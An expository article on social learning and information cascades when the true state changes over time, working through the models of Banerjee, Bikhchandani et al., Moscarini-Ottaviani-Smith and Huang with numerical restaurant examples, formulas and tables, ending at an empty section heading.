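# Social learning when the truth changes over time

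## What is social learning, and what is different when the truth can move?

Social learning means revising beliefs by watching what other people do, seeing how it turns out for them, or talking to them. Sociologists and anthropologists had long modelled it with mechanical rules of imitation. Economists began studying it seriously in the early 1990s and asked what happens when everyone reasons well. People do learn this way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, cites a street experiment in which helpers stared up at nothing and drew a crowd that stared up too. It also cites transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned them down.

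Most of the theory assumes that the fact people are learning about doesn't change. The kidney is either good or not, and the question is whether the people in the queue ever find out. But restaurants lose their cooks, demand for a crop falls, and one web browser overtakes another. A smaller body of theory keeps most of the fixed-fact model but lets the fact change while people are still learning about it.

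### A truth that stays put

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. Everybody knows that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, equally reliable for everyone, and sees where the people before her went. Suppose that 99 of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A arrives first. She goes to A. The second person works out what the first one's hint must have been, finds that it cancels her own, relies on the 51 per cent and goes to A as well. She would have gone there with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as the second was. All hundred eat at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

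Nobody here reasons badly, but when the second person ignores her hint, everyone behind her can't learn from it. If she had followed it, the third person would have gone to B, and so would the rest. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality.

In his formal model, which is more abstract than the restaurant example, the options are points on a line, exactly one of them has a payoff, and some people get no hint about which one it is. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently arrived at the same idea with only two options, and their version is the easiest to work through. The *state* is the fact that determines which choice is right, here which restaurant is better. A *private signal* is evidence that only one person sees, and its accuracy, α, is the probability that it matches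 the state. The *public belief*, q, is the probability that an observer who saw only the past choices would give to one of the states, say "A is better".

Suppose α = 0.8 and both restaurants are initially equally likely to be the better one. The first diner has only her signal to go on, so if she chooses A, everyone knows that her signal favoured A, and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second diner whose signal also favours A follows her. A second diner whose signal favours B has one piece of evidence each way and is indifferent, and we assume for now that she follows her own signal. So if the first two diners both choose A, both had signals for A. The probability of two such signals is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if A is better and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if B is better, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of A and q is about 0.94. If the third diner has a signal for B, it counts 4 to 1 against A and reduces the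 odds to 4 to 1, still in favour of A. She therefore chooses A, as she would have with the opposite signal.

She is in an *information cascade*, a run of periods in which people act on the public belief regardless of their private signals, so their actions reveal nothing new. In this model a cascade runs whenever q is above α or below 1 − α, because a single signal is then too weak to change anyone's action. A *herd* is any run of identical actions, whether or not people are ignoring their signals. The first two diners in A form a herd, but the cascade begins only with the third, because the first two each followed their own evidence.

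The rule for ties affects the odds. Bikhchandani and his co-authors let an indifferent person toss a coin, so the second diner in A may have had a signal for B and chosen A by coin toss. The odds after two diners in A are then only 6 to 1, and q is about 0.86. A third diner with a signal for B still finds A the better bet, but only narrowly, at 1.5 to 1.

With a fixed state, the cascade never stops. The fourth diner learns nothing from the third's choice, so she faces the same public belief and makes the same choice, as does everyone after her. Bikhchandani and colleagues write that "a cascade once started will last forever, even if it is wrong". Their formula for the chance that the cascade is right is α(α + 1) / [2(1 − α + α²)], which is 6 in 7 when α = 0.8. In the other one case in seven, diners keep choosing the worse restaurant forever. (If indifferent people follow their own signals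 instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to one in seventeen.) A diner who relied only on her own signal would be right 80 per cent of the time, so under the coin-toss rule, watching others raises her accuracy by about six percentage points. If diners could see each other's signals as well as their choices, late arrivals would almost surely be right.

Cascades also form fast. Under the coin-toss rule, the chance that none has started after ten diners is about one in ten thousand. Cascades therefore rest on little evidence. A crowd of a thousand in a restaurant reflects the evidence of only the first two or so. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public announcement slightly less informative than one person's private signal is enough to make the next person use her own evidence again.

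The lock-in depends on choices being coarse. A diner can only pick A or B, so her choice doesn't show how strongly she favors it. Banerjee contrasts his result with a case in which each person announces a best guess of some unknown average and is penalized according to the size of her error. Each guess then reveals what that person knew, and the sequence of guesses converges on the truth. This matters for one family of models discussed below, in which the truth moves and people report numbers.

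### Three ways for the truth to move

The simplest way to let the truth move is to allow a single jump. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered this case in their original paper. The state is fixed for the first hundred people, may then be redrawn, and stays fixed afterward. Nobody is told whether it changed. This case shows that a settled custom can break down, but after the jump the world is static again and a new cascade can last permanently.

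*Social learning in a changing world* (Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, 1998) models a state that keeps changing. The state has two values and flips with probability ε after each person's decision, so one restaurant stays better for 1/ε periods on average, or twenty diners when ε = 0.05. The rest of the setup is as before. People act in turn, see all the earlier choices, and each get one signal about the current state.

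Other facts have no two values to flip between. Demand for a crop is a quantity, and it creeps. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, let the state θ follow the rule

θ next period = ρθ + a random shock,

where the shock is normally distributed with mean zero and ρ, usually a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the current value that carries over. When ρ is close to 1 the quantity wanders far before it drifts back towards its average. People see a noisy reading of the current θ and some of their neighbours' past estimates, and they try to make an estimate of their own that is as close as possible to θ. Since an estimate can take any value, it doesn't blot out its author's signal in the way a choice between two restaurants can. The difficulty is that the neighbours' estimates describe a θ that has since moved, and mix recent evidence with old.

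In all these models, people know the rule by which the truth changes. A diner doesn't know whether the kitchens have traded places, but she does know ε. This is a generous assumption, and much of what follows depends on it, because knowing ε lets her work out exactly how much to distrust yesterday's crowd.

### How a belief ages

Suppose that the public belief in A is q, that a period goes by, and that nobody learns anything. A is the better restaurant now if it was better before and the state didn't flip, which has probability (1 − ε)q, or if B was better and the state did flip, which has probability ε(1 − q). Adding the two gives

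new q = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = (1 − 2ε)q + ε.

The factor 1 − 2ε can also be derived by treating flips as redraws. Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, points out that flipping the state with probability ε is the same as redrawing it with a fair coin with probability 2ε, since half of the redraws leave it unchanged. So the old belief still holds in full with probability 1 − 2ε, and the right belief is one half with probability 2ε. The new q is the average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, so each period without new information multiplies the distance between q and one half by 1 − 2ε.

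With ε = 0.05, the rule is to multiply by 0.9 and add 0.05. Here are three steps starting from q = 0.9, with signals of accuracy 0.8.

| Periods without news | Public belief in A | Belief in A of a diner whose own signal favours B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.69 | A |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.61 | A |
| 2 | 0.824 | 0.54 | A |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.49 | B |

For three diners in a row, the public belief outweighs a contrary signal. Their choices therefore add no information, and the belief weakens as the evidence behind it ages. By the fourth diner, it has fallen below 0.8, low enough for a signal for B to decide her choice. She has heard no announcement, and perhaps neither kitchen has changed, but the earlier evidence is now too old to outweigh her signal. Moscarini and colleagues prove that every cascade in their model eventually ends this way.

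Ageing also breaks the tie that arose in the fixed model. After the first diner chooses A, q is 0.8, but it ages to 0.77 before the second diner chooses. Her signal is about the present, so it is worth the full 0.8. If it favours B, she goes to B instead of tossing a coin.

The belief settles at one half only because the two switches are equally likely. Moscarini and Ottaviani (1995) allow their probabilities to differ in *Economic Models of Social Learning*. If A stops being the better option with probability 0.06 per period and becomes better again with probability 0.02, then without new evidence the belief that A is better moves towards 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. This is the base rate, the share of time that A is better in the long run.

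For a drifting quantity, the same decay appears as a widening margin of error. If someone's estimate of θ has error variance v today and she gets no news, her best estimate next period is ρ times today's, and its error variance is ρ²v plus the variance of the shock. With ρ = 0.9 and a shock variance of 1, if she starts out knowing θ exactly, her error variance rises from 0 to 1, then 1.81, then about 2.47. It levels off near 5.3, the same error variance as for someone who knows only the long-run average.

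### What to measure when nothing converges

When the state is fixed, the natural test of social learning is whether beliefs and actions settle on the right answer as more and more people act. This test doesn't work once the state can flip, because there is no single right answer to settle on. A group that all chose correctly today and stuck to that choice would be wrong after the next flip. Certainty about the current state is also impossible, because even an observer who knew yesterday's state for sure could assign only probability 1 − ε to it still holding today.

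Less obviously, a group has to keep checking for change even when it is right. If everyone is right today, it makes sense for a newcomer to copy them. But if all newcomers copy, their actions reveal nothing new, and the group doesn't notice when the truth changes. Levy, Pęski and Vieille (2024), in *Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment*, conclude that a society can respond to change only if people regularly act on fresh information, and that this significantly limits what anyone can gain from watching others.

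So theorists look for a steady state instead of a limit. In a steady state, people use the same rules in every period and their errors have the same statistics, even though the state itself keeps changing. Success means *tracking* the state, or following it with a bounded error, and there are several ways to measure it.

Long-run accuracy is the share of choices that match the state at the time of the choice. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, a diner who ignores the crowd is right 80 per cent of the time, and one who knew yesterday's state exactly would be right 95 per cent of the time, so social learning can add at most 15 percentage points. When the state is a drifting quantity, accuracy is measured by the typical size of the error. In the model of Dasaratha and colleagues, with shocks and signal errors that both have variance 1, a private signal alone leaves an error variance of 1. Adding perfect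 knowledge of last period's θ would reduce it to one half.

Average accuracy doesn't show when errors occur, though. Suppose the state changes every hundred periods. In one town, everybody is right except during the five periods after each change, when everybody is wrong. In another, a random 5 per cent of people are wrong at any time. Both towns average 95 per cent accuracy, but only in the first does everybody act on outdated information at once. To capture this difference, we need to measure how long most people keep acting on the old state after a change. Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022), in a draft of the same title, call this period "inertia", and in their model its length determines how good the outcome is when changes are rare.

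Huang instead measures the share of periods in which the action differs from the previous one. The state switches in a share ε of periods. Private signals switch in a share ε + 2(1 − 2ε)α(1 − α), because errors in the signals cause additional switches. With the numbers used here, signals switch in about 34 per cent of periods and the state in 5 per cent. Comparing actions with these two rates shows whether behaviour changes more or less often than the state does. This measure should be used with one of the others, since a town that copied the state perfectly but ten periods late would switch exactly as often as the state.

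## Why does every cascade end, and when does none begin?

In the earlier table of ageing beliefs, the fourth diner went back to her own signal although nothing new had happened. Moscarini and colleagues prove that every cascade in their model ends this way, and they work out the longest it can last. They also find that no cascade starts if the state changes too erratically. The arguments need little more than Bayes' rule and some algebra.

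### The rules of the model

A diner gets a payoff of 1 for picking the better restaurant and 0 for picking the worse one, so she picks the one she thinks is more likely to be better. As before, she sees earlier diners' choices but not their signals, and she doesn't learn how their meals turned out.

Suppose the public belief in A is q and her signal favours B. By Bayes' rule, her own belief in A is then

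(1 − α)q / [(1 − α)q + α(1 − q)],

which is above one half exactly when q is above α. The cascade region is therefore the same as with a fixed state: q above α or below 1 − α. The switching probability doesn't enter, because the state flips only after she has chosen. Between the two boundaries, and on them, she does what her signal favours. (Moscarini and colleagues let an indifferent person follow her own signal, the assumption least favourable to herding.)

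What ε does affect is the belief that the next diner starts from. If q was between the boundaries, the last choice revealed a signal. The next diner takes that signal into account and then ages the result by one period. After a choice of A this gives

new q = (1 − 2ε) × αq / [αq + (1 − α)(1 − q)] + ε,

and after a choice of B

new q = (1 − 2ε) × (1 − α)q / [(1 − α)q + α(1 − q)] + ε.

If q was in the cascade region, the last choice revealed nothing, so q changes only by the ageing rule, new q = (1 − 2ε)q + ε.

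Outside a cascade, the public belief q rises or falls depending on which signals people happen to receive. During a cascade, q doesn't depend on new signals, so anyone who has followed the choices so far can calculate it for every period until the cascade ends.

### Why a cascade ends without any news

Suppose there is a cascade on A, so that q is above α. Each period of ageing multiplies q − ½ by 1 − 2ε, so after h periods it is (1 − 2ε)^h times its starting value. If ε lies strictly between 0 and 1, then 1 − 2ε lies strictly between −1 and 1, and its powers shrink towards zero. The cascade continues only while q is more than α − ½ away from one half. Since α − ½ is a fixed positive number, the distance falls to that number or below it after finitely many periods. The next diner then follows her own signal, and her choice is informative again.

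With ε = 0, the factor is 1, q never moves, and the cascade is permanent, as in the fixed model. Any positive ε makes the cascade finite. The proof holds even if the state hasn't flipped. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a single possible change can dislodge a cascade, whether or not the change happens. When the risk recurs every period, the small doubts add up, and the cascade is certain to end.

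During a cascade, confidence that A is better declines predictably, even though a careful reasoner who expects to be less confident tomorrow should normally be less confident already. Her expected belief tomorrow should equal her belief today, which is the defining property of a martingale. The public belief is a martingale in the fixed model, but Moscarini and Ottaviani note that it stops being one when the state can change, because "A is better" then refers to a different fact in each period. The diners' belief that A was better on the evening when the second diner chose it stays the same throughout the cascade, since nobody learns anything about that evening, but they become less confident that A is still better.

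### A cascade from start to finish

Suppose α is still 0.8 but the state changes more slowly, with ε = 0.01, so that the better restaurant stays better for a hundred diners on average. The public belief starts at 0.5, and the first two diners both choose A.

The first choice reveals a signal for A and raises q to 0.8, which falls to 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.794 before the second diner decides. Because this is just under α, she would have chosen B if her signal had favored B, so her choice of A reveals a second signal for A. That raises q to 0.8 × 0.794 / (0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.206) = 0.939. By the next decision q has fallen to 0.930, which is still above α, so the third diner is in a cascade.

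| Diner | Public belief in A before she chooses | Her belief in A if her signal favours B | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.20 | Follows her signal |
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.49 | Follows her signal |
| 3 | 0.930 | 0.77 | Chooses A regardless |
| 10 | 0.874 | 0.63 | Chooses A regardless |
| 20 | 0.805 | 0.51 | Chooses A regardless |
| 21 | 0.799 | 0.499 | Follows her signal |

The third through the twentieth diners imitate. During that time, the chance that A is the wrong restaurant rises from 7 per cent to just under 20 per cent, and it passes 20 per cent at the twenty-first diner's turn.

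Each of the eighteen diners is right to imitate. By imitating, the third has a 93 per cent chance of a good dinner and the twentieth has an 80.5 per cent chance, and the average over all eighteen is about 86 per cent. Any of them would have an 80 per cent chance if she followed her own signal. The advantage of copying shrinks with each diner, and the cascade ends as soon as that advantage is gone.

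Most likely neither kitchen has changed in the meantime, since the chance of no flip over the eighteen periods is 0.99^18, or about 83 per cent. But suppose that B became better just as the cascade began, and stayed better. About four out of five imitators then have a private signal favouring B but still go to A. None of them can tell that the others have similar doubts. Moscarini and colleagues suggest this is one reason a common practice can persist longer than it should.

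Given the public belief, the twenty-first diner's signal favours A with a probability of about 68 per cent. If it does, her choice lifts q back to 0.932 and another nineteen people imitate. Forty people in a row will then have chosen A, although only three of their choices carried any information. So a herd can continue after a cascade ends. If her signal favours B, q falls to 0.499 and nothing is left of the evidence from the first two diners. Whether actions change more or less often than the state is a separate calculation.

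A longer herd does not make the public belief any stronger. In this example, people stop revealing their signals once q exceeds 0.8, and the last signal revealed can raise q to 0.932 at most. A diner who sees forty people at A has no more reason to follow them than a diner who sees a cascade that has just begun.

### The longest possible cascade

The second cascade in this example was one person longer than the first because it began from a slightly higher belief. To find the longest cascade possible, start from the highest belief at which a choice still reveals a signal, which is q = α, and let one more signal for A arrive. The belief becomes

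α² / [α² + (1 − α)²].

The denominator equals 1 − 2α(1 − α), and the distance of this belief from one half works out as (α − ½) / [1 − 2α(1 − α)]. It ages once before the first imitator chooses and once more after each imitator. After h imitators it has aged h + 1 times, so its distance from one half is

(1 − 2ε)^(h+1) × (α − ½) / [1 − 2α(1 − α)].

The cascade is over when this is no larger than α − ½. The factor α − ½ cancels, which leaves

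(1 − 2ε)^(h+1) ≤ 1 − 2α(1 − α).

Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, turns this into h + 1 ≥ K, where

K = log(1 − 2α(1 − α)) / log(1 − 2ε).

The number of imitators is the smallest whole number h that satisfies the condition, and it is always less than K. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, K is 19.1, so no cascade can exceed nineteen people. The second cascade in the example reached that limit.

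The next table gives the longest possible cascade, in people, for several other combinations.

| Signal accuracy α | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 326 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 272 | 26 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 192 | 19 | 3 | 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 99 | 9 | 1 | none | none |

Cascades get longer towards the left because old evidence stays relevant for longer when the state changes less often. For small ε, log(1 − 2ε) is close to −2ε, so cascades can last about twice as long when the state changes half as often.

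Less obviously, cascades also get longer towards the top, where signals are worse. Poor signals weaken the crowd's evidence, which makes a cascade easier to upset, but they also weaken the newcomer's signal, which makes it harder, and the second effect is stronger. With α = 0.6, two signals for A produce a belief of 0.69 at most, and the newcomer's own signal is worth 0.6. The crowd's belief is 0.19 from one half and hers is 0.10, so the crowd's distance has to shrink by almost half before her signal can match it. With α = 0.9, the beliefs are 0.99 and 0.9, which are 0.49 and 0.40 from one half. Two very good signals are hardly better than one, since no belief can go beyond certainty, so the crowd's distance has to shrink by only 18 per cent. Each period removes the same share of the distance, 2ε, in both cases, so the larger reduction takes longer.

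A state lasts 1/ε periods on average. Because 1 − 2α(1 − α) is never below one half, K is never more than about 0.35/ε. A single cascade can therefore last for at most about a third of the average time between flips, and for less than a fifth of it when α = 0.8. This is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about a permanent consensus, although several cascades on the same action can follow one another, as they did above.

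Having more customers doesn't end a cascade sooner, because their choices reveal nothing while it lasts. Suppose ten times as many people dine each evening, but the kitchens change no more often than before. The switching probability per diner is then a tenth of what it was, so a cascade includes roughly ten times as many people and lasts about the same number of evenings.

The ε in the formula is also the rate of change that people believe in. If diners think the state changes half as often as it does, their cascades last about twice as long as they would if diners knew the true rate. If they are sure that it never changes, a cascade goes on forever, no matter how often the kitchens trade places. The limit on K therefore depends heavily on the assumption that everyone knows the true rate.

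Moscarini and colleagues mention another simplification, which is that each person chooses once and cares only about the immediate result. In research on a single decision-maker who experiments over a long time, change has two opposite effects. It makes new information more valuable now, because old information has become less reliable, and less valuable later, because the new information will become less reliable too. Only the first effect matters to a diner who cares only about tonight's meal, so change clearly discourages uninformative imitation in this model. The effect might be less clear among regulars, who could explore tonight to choose better next month.

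### When no cascade begins

The word "none" in the table marks the cases in which K is below 1, so that not even one person would imitate. K exceeds 1 exactly when 1 − 2α(1 − α) is smaller than 1 − 2ε, that is, when

ε < α(1 − α).

Moscarini and colleagues derive this threshold for cascades on a single action. A cascade on A starts only if the public belief rises above α. Each further choice of A raises the belief, which then falls as the information ages. If the fall is at least as large as the rise when the belief is at α, the belief can't go above α.

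With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16. If ε = 0.2, the public belief would level off at about 0.755 even if every diner had chosen A, because at that point one more signal for A adds exactly as much as one period of ageing removes. That is below 0.8, so a newcomer with a signal for B still goes to B. If ε = 0.15, just under the threshold, three choices of A in a row take the belief to 0.71, 0.785 and then 0.805. The last value is above 0.8, so the fourth diner imitates. The belief then ages to 0.714, so the fifth diner uses her own signal again and the cascade ends after one person.

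Below the threshold, a cascade eventually begins with probability one, because a short run of matching signals is enough to start one and every new stretch of diners has some chance of producing such a run. The same argument applies after each cascade ends, so cascades recur.

The product α(1 − α) is largest when α is one half, where it equals 1/4, and it falls as signals improve. If ε is 1/4 or more, no cascade can begin at any signal accuracy above one half. With very accurate signals, even a fairly stable state changes too often for cascades to begin. At α = 0.95 the threshold is 0.0475, so a state that lasts twenty periods on average (ε = 0.05) produces no cascades.

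In this model, diners gain nothing from watching each other if no cascade ever begins. Outside the cascade region, every diner does what her own signal favours, so without a cascade she makes the same choice she would have made alone and is right with probability α. Only imitators do better than α. But their imitation hurts those who arrive later and can learn nothing from them, much like the herd externality in Banerjee's restaurant example.

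When ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, nobody loses anything from the absence of a cascade. A person who knew yesterday's state for certain would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as with a signal. But when ε is between 0.16 and 0.2, knowing yesterday's state would be more useful than a single signal, and earlier choices never reveal that state clearly enough to change anyone's mind.

### A state that almost always flips

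The past becomes a less reliable guide as ε rises to ½. At ε = ½, yesterday's state gives no information about today's, and a single period of ageing moves any belief to one half. Above ½, the past is informative again, because the state has probably switched since yesterday. If a good cook works in the two kitchens on alternate evenings and rarely misses a turn, then knowing that A was better yesterday is a strong reason to go to B tonight.

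The public belief now swings from one side of one half to the other, because the factor 1 − 2ε is negative. Once it swings widely enough, diners go to A, B, A, B in turn, whatever their signals favour. Moscarini and colleagues call this a cascade on alternating actions and show that it arises if and only if

ε > 1 − α(1 − α),

which for α = 0.8 means above 0.84.

Relabelling the restaurants explains the symmetry with the earlier threshold. If we swap their names every second evening, a state that flips with probability ε under the old names flips with probability 1 − ε under the new ones, and a strict alternation between A and B becomes a run on a single name. The results for slow change therefore carry over. For example, with ε = 0.99 and α = 0.8, if the first diner chooses A and the second B, the next eighteen continue the alternation before someone consults her own signal. The formula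 for K still holds if we replace 1 − 2ε with its absolute value.

Since 1 − α(1 − α) is never below 3/4, the two thresholds together rule out cascades of either kind whenever ε lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The paper includes the alternating case "for completeness more than for economic relevance". In a market, this case would mean that the better product changes after almost every purchase, which is probably rare.

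### Cascades that last forever

The proof that cascades end relied on the belief drifting towards one half, which is never in the cascade region. When the switching probabilities are unequal, the belief instead drifts towards the base rate, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose that A stops being the better restaurant with probability 0.01 per period and becomes better again with probability 0.04. In the long run A is better 0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that signals are correct with a probability of only 0.7. A cascade on A runs whenever q is above 0.7, and without new evidence q moves towards 0.8, so the cascade never ends. Even when the original evidence no longer matters, a diner with a signal for B still puts the chance that A is better at 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63 per cent, and goes to A.

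Cascades on B do end in the same town. When one starts, the belief in A is at least about 0.19, and the drift lifts it back over 0.3 after at most four imitators. Diners then follow their own signals again until enough signals in a row favour A, after which everybody goes to A for good. Whenever B becomes better, it stays better for 25 periods on average, and everybody eats at the wrong place throughout. About seven in ten of their private signals favour B during that time, which would soon convince the diners if they could share them.

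Every cascade eventually stops if both switching probabilities are positive and the long-run belief lies outside the cascade region. Moscarini and Ottaviani left out the second condition in their 1995 survey, and the example shows that it is needed. Moscarini and colleagues stated it in 1998. With that condition, their argument also covers more than two states, provided that the state can get from any value to any other.

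The exception arises only when the base rate is above α or below 1 − α, so that the base rate is a better guide than a signal. A diner who had never seen another customer would also go to A every time, so the crowd isn't misleading anyone. Diners here are right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they followed their signals. But the town loses the chance to pool those signals and notice when B has become better.

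A cascade still ends when the base rate is just outside the cascade region, but it can last much longer. Suppose α = 0.8 and the belief starts at 0.93, then moves 2 per cent of the remaining distance towards the base rate each period. The belief falls below 0.8 after 18 periods if the base rate is 0.5, and after 131 if it is 0.79. The bound K assumes equal switching probabilities, so it doesn't apply when the base rate is 0.79.

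Whether a wrong herd lasts also depends on how strong private signals can be. Moscarini and colleagues keep α below 1 and the same for everyone, so no single signal can outweigh a sufficiently confident crowd. They credit Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological outcomes of observational learning*, with showing that lasting agreement on a wrong action in a fixed world depends on such a limit. If people occasionally receive almost conclusive signals, those signals can overturn any public belief short of certainty, and wrong herds break up even when the state never changes. The ageing of information is therefore most needed to break up wrong herds when nobody's private evidence is very strong.

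A permanent cascade can also arise with equal switching probabilities if people have a safe option. Moscarini and colleagues remark that "insurance actions" can extend the cascade region to moderate beliefs, but they give no example. Suppose there is a third restaurant, C, which everyone knows gives a payoff of 0.85 whatever the state. With α = 0.8 and q = 0.5, even a diner with a favourable signal has only an 80 per cent chance of picking the better of A and B, so she goes to C. The same holds for every public belief between about 0.41 and 0.59. Because everybody eats at C regardless of their signals, their choices reveal nothing, and the chance that the state has switched moves the public belief further towards 0.5. If ε is 0.01, a diner who knew yesterday's state could pick the better of A and B 99 per cent of the time, but nobody ever tries either restaurant to find out.

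## Do actions change more often than the truth does?

Cascades keep a crowd doing the same thing, while misleading signals push people to switch when the truth hasn't changed. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave a first answer in 1992 with a numerical example, which they offered as a theory of fads.

### A fad that starts after the hundredth person

The example uses the single possible change described earlier. Signals have an accuracy of 0.9, and an indifferent diner chooses by tossing a coin. Before the 101st diner arrives, there is a 0.1 chance that the better restaurant is redrawn by a fair coin toss, so it changes with probability 0.05. Everyone knows these probabilities.

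By then a cascade has almost certainly started. Suppose it is on A. With these numbers a cascade is right with probability 0.940, so a single contrary signal can't break it. The possible redraw lowers the public belief in A to 0.9 × 0.940 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.896, just under the accuracy of one signal. If the 101st diner's signal favours B, she puts A's chances at 0.488 and chooses B. If the 102nd diner's signal also favours B, she chooses B too, and a cascade on B begins.

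Two signals for B arrive with probability 0.01 if A is now better and 0.81 if B is. The public belief is 0.8956 for A and 0.1044 for B, so the overall probability of two B signals is 0.8956 × 0.01 + 0.1044 × 0.81 = 0.0935. The crowd is therefore at least 87 per cent more likely to reverse than the state is to have changed.

The probability of 0.0935 is a lower bound because it counts only immediate reversals. If the 101st diner goes to B and the 102nd to A, their signals cancel, and the 103rd diner is in the same position as the 101st was. Including all these later chances raises the probability of a reversal to about 0.103.

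The formulas in the paper's appendix make it possible to split the 0.0935 by what had happened before.

| Crowd at first | State | Probability of an immediate reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Unchanged | 0.0465 |
| Right | Changed | 0.0381 |
| Right | Unchanged | 0.0089 |
| Wrong | Changed | less than 0.0001 |

Half of these reversals correct a cascade that was wrong from the start. Another 41 per cent follow a real change, and about 10 per cent are false alarms. If diners could see all earlier signals, they would almost surely have no old mistake to correct and would notice a change within about ten people, so the probability of a reversal would be very close to 0.05.

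Bikhchandani and colleagues describe fads as "seemingly whimsical swings in mass behavior without obvious external stimulus", but most of the swings in their example are improvements. Once the crowd has settled again, it is right with probability 0.979, compared with 0.940 before the possible change. Because people are unsure whether the state has changed, a few more of them use their own signals, which improves the crowd's accuracy by more than the possible change reduces it.

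The result in this example depends on how likely a redraw is. If the chance were 0.08 instead of 0.1, the public belief would fall only to 0.904, so nobody would leave the cascade. Behaviour would never change, although the state would change with probability 0.04. The threshold is a redraw chance of 0.09. A single possible change in the state can therefore make actions switch more often than the state does, or not at all.

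### The long-run order

In the model of Moscarini and colleagues, cascades can form when ε is below α(1 − α), but none lasts forever, however small ε is, because the state can flip in every period. Huang uses this to show that, for any ε in that range, actions in the long run switch more often than the state but less often than private signals.

Huang assumes that an indifferent diner copies the person before her, so actions switch only when a diner strictly prefers the other restaurant. When ε is between α(1 − α) and one half, there are no cascades, so actions switch exactly as often as signals do.

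Diners' actions can't switch more often than their signals do, apart from possibly one extra switch at the very start. If several consecutive diners have signals that favour A, then once one of them goes to A, the rest do too, since each either follows her own signal or copies the person before her. Each stretch of matching signals therefore contains at most one switch of action.

Actions change strictly less often than signals do, because diners in a cascade ignore their own signals. Suppose the first imitator in a cascade on A has a signal for B and the second has one for A. The signal has switched, but both diners go to A. This happens with probability at least (1 − ε)α(1 − α), or about 0.16 when α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01. Cascades also recur. With these numbers, two choices in a row that agree with the public belief are enough to start one, and Huang's bound on the average time from the start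 of one cascade to the start of the next is 27 periods. A positive share of signal switches therefore leads to no change in action.

### Where the 44 periods come from

To compare how often actions and the state change, Huang needs an upper limit on how long the same action lasts on average. The limit follows from the maximum length of a cascade, K, which is 19.1 in this example, and from the fact that one opposing action outside a cascade flips the public belief.

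To see why it flips, suppose the public belief favours A but is below α. A signal for B then outweighs everything the diners have learned from earlier choices. The diner who receives it goes to B, and her choice reveals the signal, so the public belief now favours B. Ageing moves this belief back towards one half but never past it.

An opposing signal is also fairly likely. When the public belief in A is q, the next signal favours B with probability α(1 − q) + (1 − α)q. This probability falls as q rises, reaching 2α(1 − α) at q = α. Outside a cascade, q is below α, so the chance of a switch is always more than 2α(1 − α), which is 0.32 when α = 0.8.

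So each diner who uses her own signal has at least a 32 per cent chance of ending the run of identical actions. On average, fewer than 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.125 diners support the current action before one opposes it. Each supporting choice takes one period and may start a cascade, which adds at most 19.1 more. The opposing choice takes one further period. The average time between switches is therefore less than

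1 + 2.125 × (1 + 19.1) = 43.7 periods.

In general the bound is

M = [1 + (1 − 2α(1 − α))K] / [2α(1 − α)].

The state changes once every 100 periods on average, and actions change more than twice as often. Signals change in 32 per cent of periods, or about once every three.

M is below 1/ε for every α and ε in the range of the theorem. It is the sum of 1 / [2α(1 − α)], which is about 3 periods here, and the allowance for cascades, which is about 41. The first term is less than half of 1/ε because ε is below α(1 − α), and the second is also less than half of 1/ε. A more stable state makes cascades longer, but only in proportion to how long the state lasts, and the factor of proportion is always too small for M to reach 1/ε.

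### How often actions really switch

M is an overestimate of the time between switches, because its calculation assumes that every supporting choice starts a cascade of maximum length. For α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, we can follow the public belief directly. Outside cascades, the belief in the favoured restaurant is nearly always close to 0.8 or 0.5.

Of 100 diners who arrive when the belief is close to 0.8, about 68 have a supporting signal, and each of them starts a cascade of 18 or 19 imitators. The other 32 switch, which leaves the belief near one half. The next diner is then almost equally likely to switch back or stay, so about 16 of the 32 switches are reversed immediately. That makes 48 switches in roughly 1,390 periods, or one every 29 periods.

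| | Share of periods with a change | Average time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| State | 1% | 100 periods |
| Actions | about 3.5% | about 29 periods |
| Private signals | 32% | about 3 periods |

Diners' choices change almost 90% less often when they watch others than when each relies on her own signal. Their choices still change more than three times as often as the restaurants' ranking does.

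In Huang's simulations, actions also change much more often than the bound requires. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, M implies at least 7,100 action changes in 100,000 periods, and the simulation had about 14,200. When ε and α − ½ both approach zero at the same rate, the simulated ratio of action changes to state changes approaches a constant close to 4, though Huang has no proof of this value.

Switches in quick succession could inflate these counts. If one diner goes to B and the next goes back to A, the count rises by two although the crowd's belief has hardly changed. Huang therefore repeated the comparison without consecutive changes. With α = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, about 8,150 action changes remained in 100,000 periods, compared with about 5,100 changes of state, so switching back and forth when the belief is near one half explains only part of the excess.

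### If everyone could see the old signals

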